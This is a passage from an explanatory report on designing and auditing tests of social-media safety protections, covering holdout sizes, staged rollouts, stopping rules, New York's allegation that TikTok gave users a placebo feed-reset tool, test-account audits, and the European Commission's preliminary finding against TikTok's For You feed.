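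Withholding the feature from 10% of people was better than withholding it from 90%. Both splits would have been equally informative, because precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller group, but the second would have left nine times as many people unprotected. Pixel Envy finds the 90/10 split odd because Google tries new features on a small group first, but this criticism is mistaken. The stronger objections concern the test's length, its size and its inclusion of minors.

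The amount of unprotected use in a test is the number of people who go without the protection multiplied by how long the test runs. Testing on 15 million people for a year creates about 5.5 billion person-days of unprotected use, while testing on 1.5 million people for a week creates about 10 million, roughly 500 times less. But short tests miss slow effects, which is why the Knight-Georgetown Institute recommends holdouts of 12 months or more.

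A platform can get long-run evidence without leaving anyone unprotected by comparing two strengths of the same limit. For example, it can allow a random half of users up to five sad videos a day and the other half up to three, and run the comparison for a year. The results also show where the limit should be, which the research on harm leaves open. They can't show how either limit compares with no limit, so this method suits protections that a platform has already decided to keep.

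A platform can exclude minors from the holdout as a precaution, but the holdout will still include teenagers who lied about their age and adults in crisis, and the results may not apply to 14-year-olds. For minors, the platform can instead compare two strengths of protection, neither weaker than the current level.

Staged release uses the delay that often occurs in a rollout to test whether a new limit works. A platform might apply the limit to 1% of users in the first week, 10% in the second, 50% in the third and everyone in the fourth, choosing the order at random. People who are still waiting serve as the comparison group, and no one waits more than three weeks. Starting with few users also reduces the harm if the limit is faulty.

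Stopping rules limit the harm to people who are waiting for the protection. The platform can check a measure of harm across the whole holdout every few days and end the test if the unprotected group is doing worse. Frequent checks raise the risk of a false alarm: testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level gives about a 19% chance of at least one. But a false alarm here only means that everyone gets the protection early, so the platform can use a sensitive rule.

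A second rule should apply to individuals. The platform could switch the protection on for any user in the holdout once, say, 20 of their last 100 videos concern sadness or self-harm. In Chase Nasca's last two weeks, at least 73 in every 100 did on average, so this rule would have switched the protection on for him. Analysts should still count such users as members of the holdout. Otherwise the comparison would lack the people with the worst feeds and make the protection look less useful than it is. Better still, analysts can use the share of users in each group who reach the threshold as the main result.

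### Alleged placebo tools

New York accuses TikTok of a different kind of test, involving people who had asked for protection. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) describes allegations made public on 7 October, when a court unsealed parts of the state's lawsuit. According to the complaint, TikTok repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, safety tools that did nothing. One was "Algo Refresh", which is supposed to reset a user's recommendations. Users allegedly believed they had reset their feeds when nothing had changed. In 2023, TikTok allegedly compared them with users who had the working tool, to study time on the app and advertising revenue.

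The complaint quotes a product manager for digital well-being who objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and that "a placebo group completely conflicts with that". TikTok responded that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features to understand how they work in the real world. It has broadly denied New York's allegations in court. (In September it settled a similar case brought by Alabama, agreeing to pay up to $300 million and to change how the app works for teenagers there.)

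A placebo group helps isolate the effect of a reset button, since people who press one may scroll differently simply because they think their feed is new. But patients in a drug trial know that they might receive a placebo, and if New York is right, TikTok's users did not know that their reset might be fake. A fake tool may also be worse than no tool, because someone who believes the problem is solved has less reason to close the app or tell a parent.

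The platform could have measured the effect honestly by giving everyone a working button and showing a reminder about it to a random half of users. Suppose 12% of those who get the reminder press the button, compared with 2% of the others, and the reminded half watches 0.5 minutes a day less on average. The reminder led an extra 10% of people to reset their feeds, so the reset lowered their viewing by

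0.5 / (0.12 − 0.02) = 5 minutes a day

The calculation assumes that the reminder has no effect on people who ignore it. The test needs more users than a placebo test because most people in both groups never use the button, but everyone who asks for a reset gets one.

### Audits with test accounts

Outside auditors can't divide real users into groups, but they can control everything a test account does. To check a protection for minors, they can open accounts that differ only in their stated age, run the same script on each, and label the videos that appear. An invented audit with 20 accounts in each cell, each recording 1,000 videos, might find these shares of sad videos:

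| Stated age | Accounts that linger on sad videos | Accounts that watch everything equally |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 30% | 6% |
| 16 | 36% | 8% |
| 30 | 45% | 10% |

Lingering raises the share of sad videos by 24 percentage points at age 13 and 35 points at age 30, so the platform could report that its protection for the youngest users cuts the rabbit hole effect by about a third. A critic could reply that lingering multiplies sad videos by 5 at age 13 and by only 4.5 at age 30. Both statements are correct, but for harm that comes from quantity, the number of videos matters more than the ratio, and 300 sad videos in 1,000 is still a lot for a 13-year-old.

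The number of accounts matters more than the number of videos. Each cell contains 20,000 videos, but the videos in one feed depend on each other because an early run of sad ones leads to more. If the share of sad videos varies between accounts with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on a difference between two cells is about 9 points. The audit therefore shows a real difference between ages 13 and 30, but not between 13 and 16. An analyst who treated every video as independent would calculate a margin of about 1 point, which is far too small. The 30 accounts in the study by Jamie and colleagues were enough only because the differences they found were large.

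Labelling errors make a protection look weaker than it is. A labeller as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in Saffari and Pierri's test would catch 52% of the relevant videos and wrongly flag 13% of the others. A true gap of 15 points between two ages would then look like a gap of 6 points, which this audit could not distinguish from chance.

Opening more test accounts does not solve every problem with an audit. A platform may act on the age it estimates from behaviour instead of the age on the account, and a script that claims to be 13 may not behave like a 13-year-old. If the account then sees harmful videos, either the limit on those videos or the age check could have failed. The script may also linger on videos more consistently than any person would, so the results show what the feed can recommend but not how many teenagers see it. Viewing histories donated by real users can provide that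 information, though people who donate may differ from those who don't.

An auditor's test accounts can also end up in a company's own experiment without the auditor knowing. If the company withholds a protection from a random 10% of accounts, the chance that at least one of 20 test accounts lacks it is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). An auditor in 2022 could have reported that TikTok's new protection was failing on some accounts when TikTok had never switched the protection on for them.

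The hardest question for an audit is whether a protection helped at all. Computer Weekly's *European Commission TikToks addictive design breaches EU law* cites Amnesty International research that found TikTok was still exposing vulnerable users to content normalising self-harm and despair, despite measures it had announced since 2024. This is good evidence that the measures are insufficient, but exposure might have been worse without them. Running the same audit before and after a change would help, but the platform alters so much else in between that the comparison can never fully isolate the effect of that change.

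### The European Commission's finding

A regulator can combine both approaches by testing a feed from outside and demanding the company's records. The European Commission used these powers to examine TikTok's "For You" feed. On 6 November 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act by failing to assess the risk of rabbit holes properly and failing to reduce it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*).

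According to Martin, officials told journalists that they had TikTok's internal documents and data, and that specialists including psychologists and psychiatrists had helped them assess roughly 20,000 videos. The investigators chose to focus on videos that were lawful and allowed under TikTok's rules, including trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok". TikTok therefore can't answer the case by saying that it removes harmful videos quickly, because none of these videos qualified for removal and the alleged harm comes from the number of them.

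The Commission found TikTok's existing measures ineffective. Its press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), gives some of the reasons.

| TikTok's measure | The Commission's preliminary view |
|---|---|
| Dispersion | Does not reduce the frequency of similar videos enough |
| Refreshing the feed | Helps only briefly |
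| "Not interested" button | Stops working after a while, because the system gives viewing time priority over the user's choice |

Other evidence supports the same conclusion about the two user controls. In the Washington Post's analysis, it took about two skips to undo the effect of one fully watched mental-health video. New York's lawsuit alleges that TikTok told users Algo Refresh would reset the algorithm, when it made only a temporary change. The verdict on dispersion has less outside support because it depends on how much repetition is too much, and the Commission has not published a figure for that.

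The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Officials said their investigation had directly inspired the rule on engagement signals in the proposed KIDS Act. Removing viewing time would simplify the next audit, because accounts that differ only in how long they watch should then receive much the same feed.

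Commission officials are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't game the tests. They also said they had not needed access to the exact algorithm. Both positions are reasonable for judging what a feed delivers, but they prevent other researchers from reproducing the tests and other platforms from knowing whether they would pass. The Commission could publish what it measures and how much repetition it will accept, and keep secret only which accounts it uses.

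TikTok rejects the finding. In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), it called the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and defended its record of giving users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can now inspect the evidence and reply in writing before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is separately investigating whether Facebook and Instagram also create rabbit holes.
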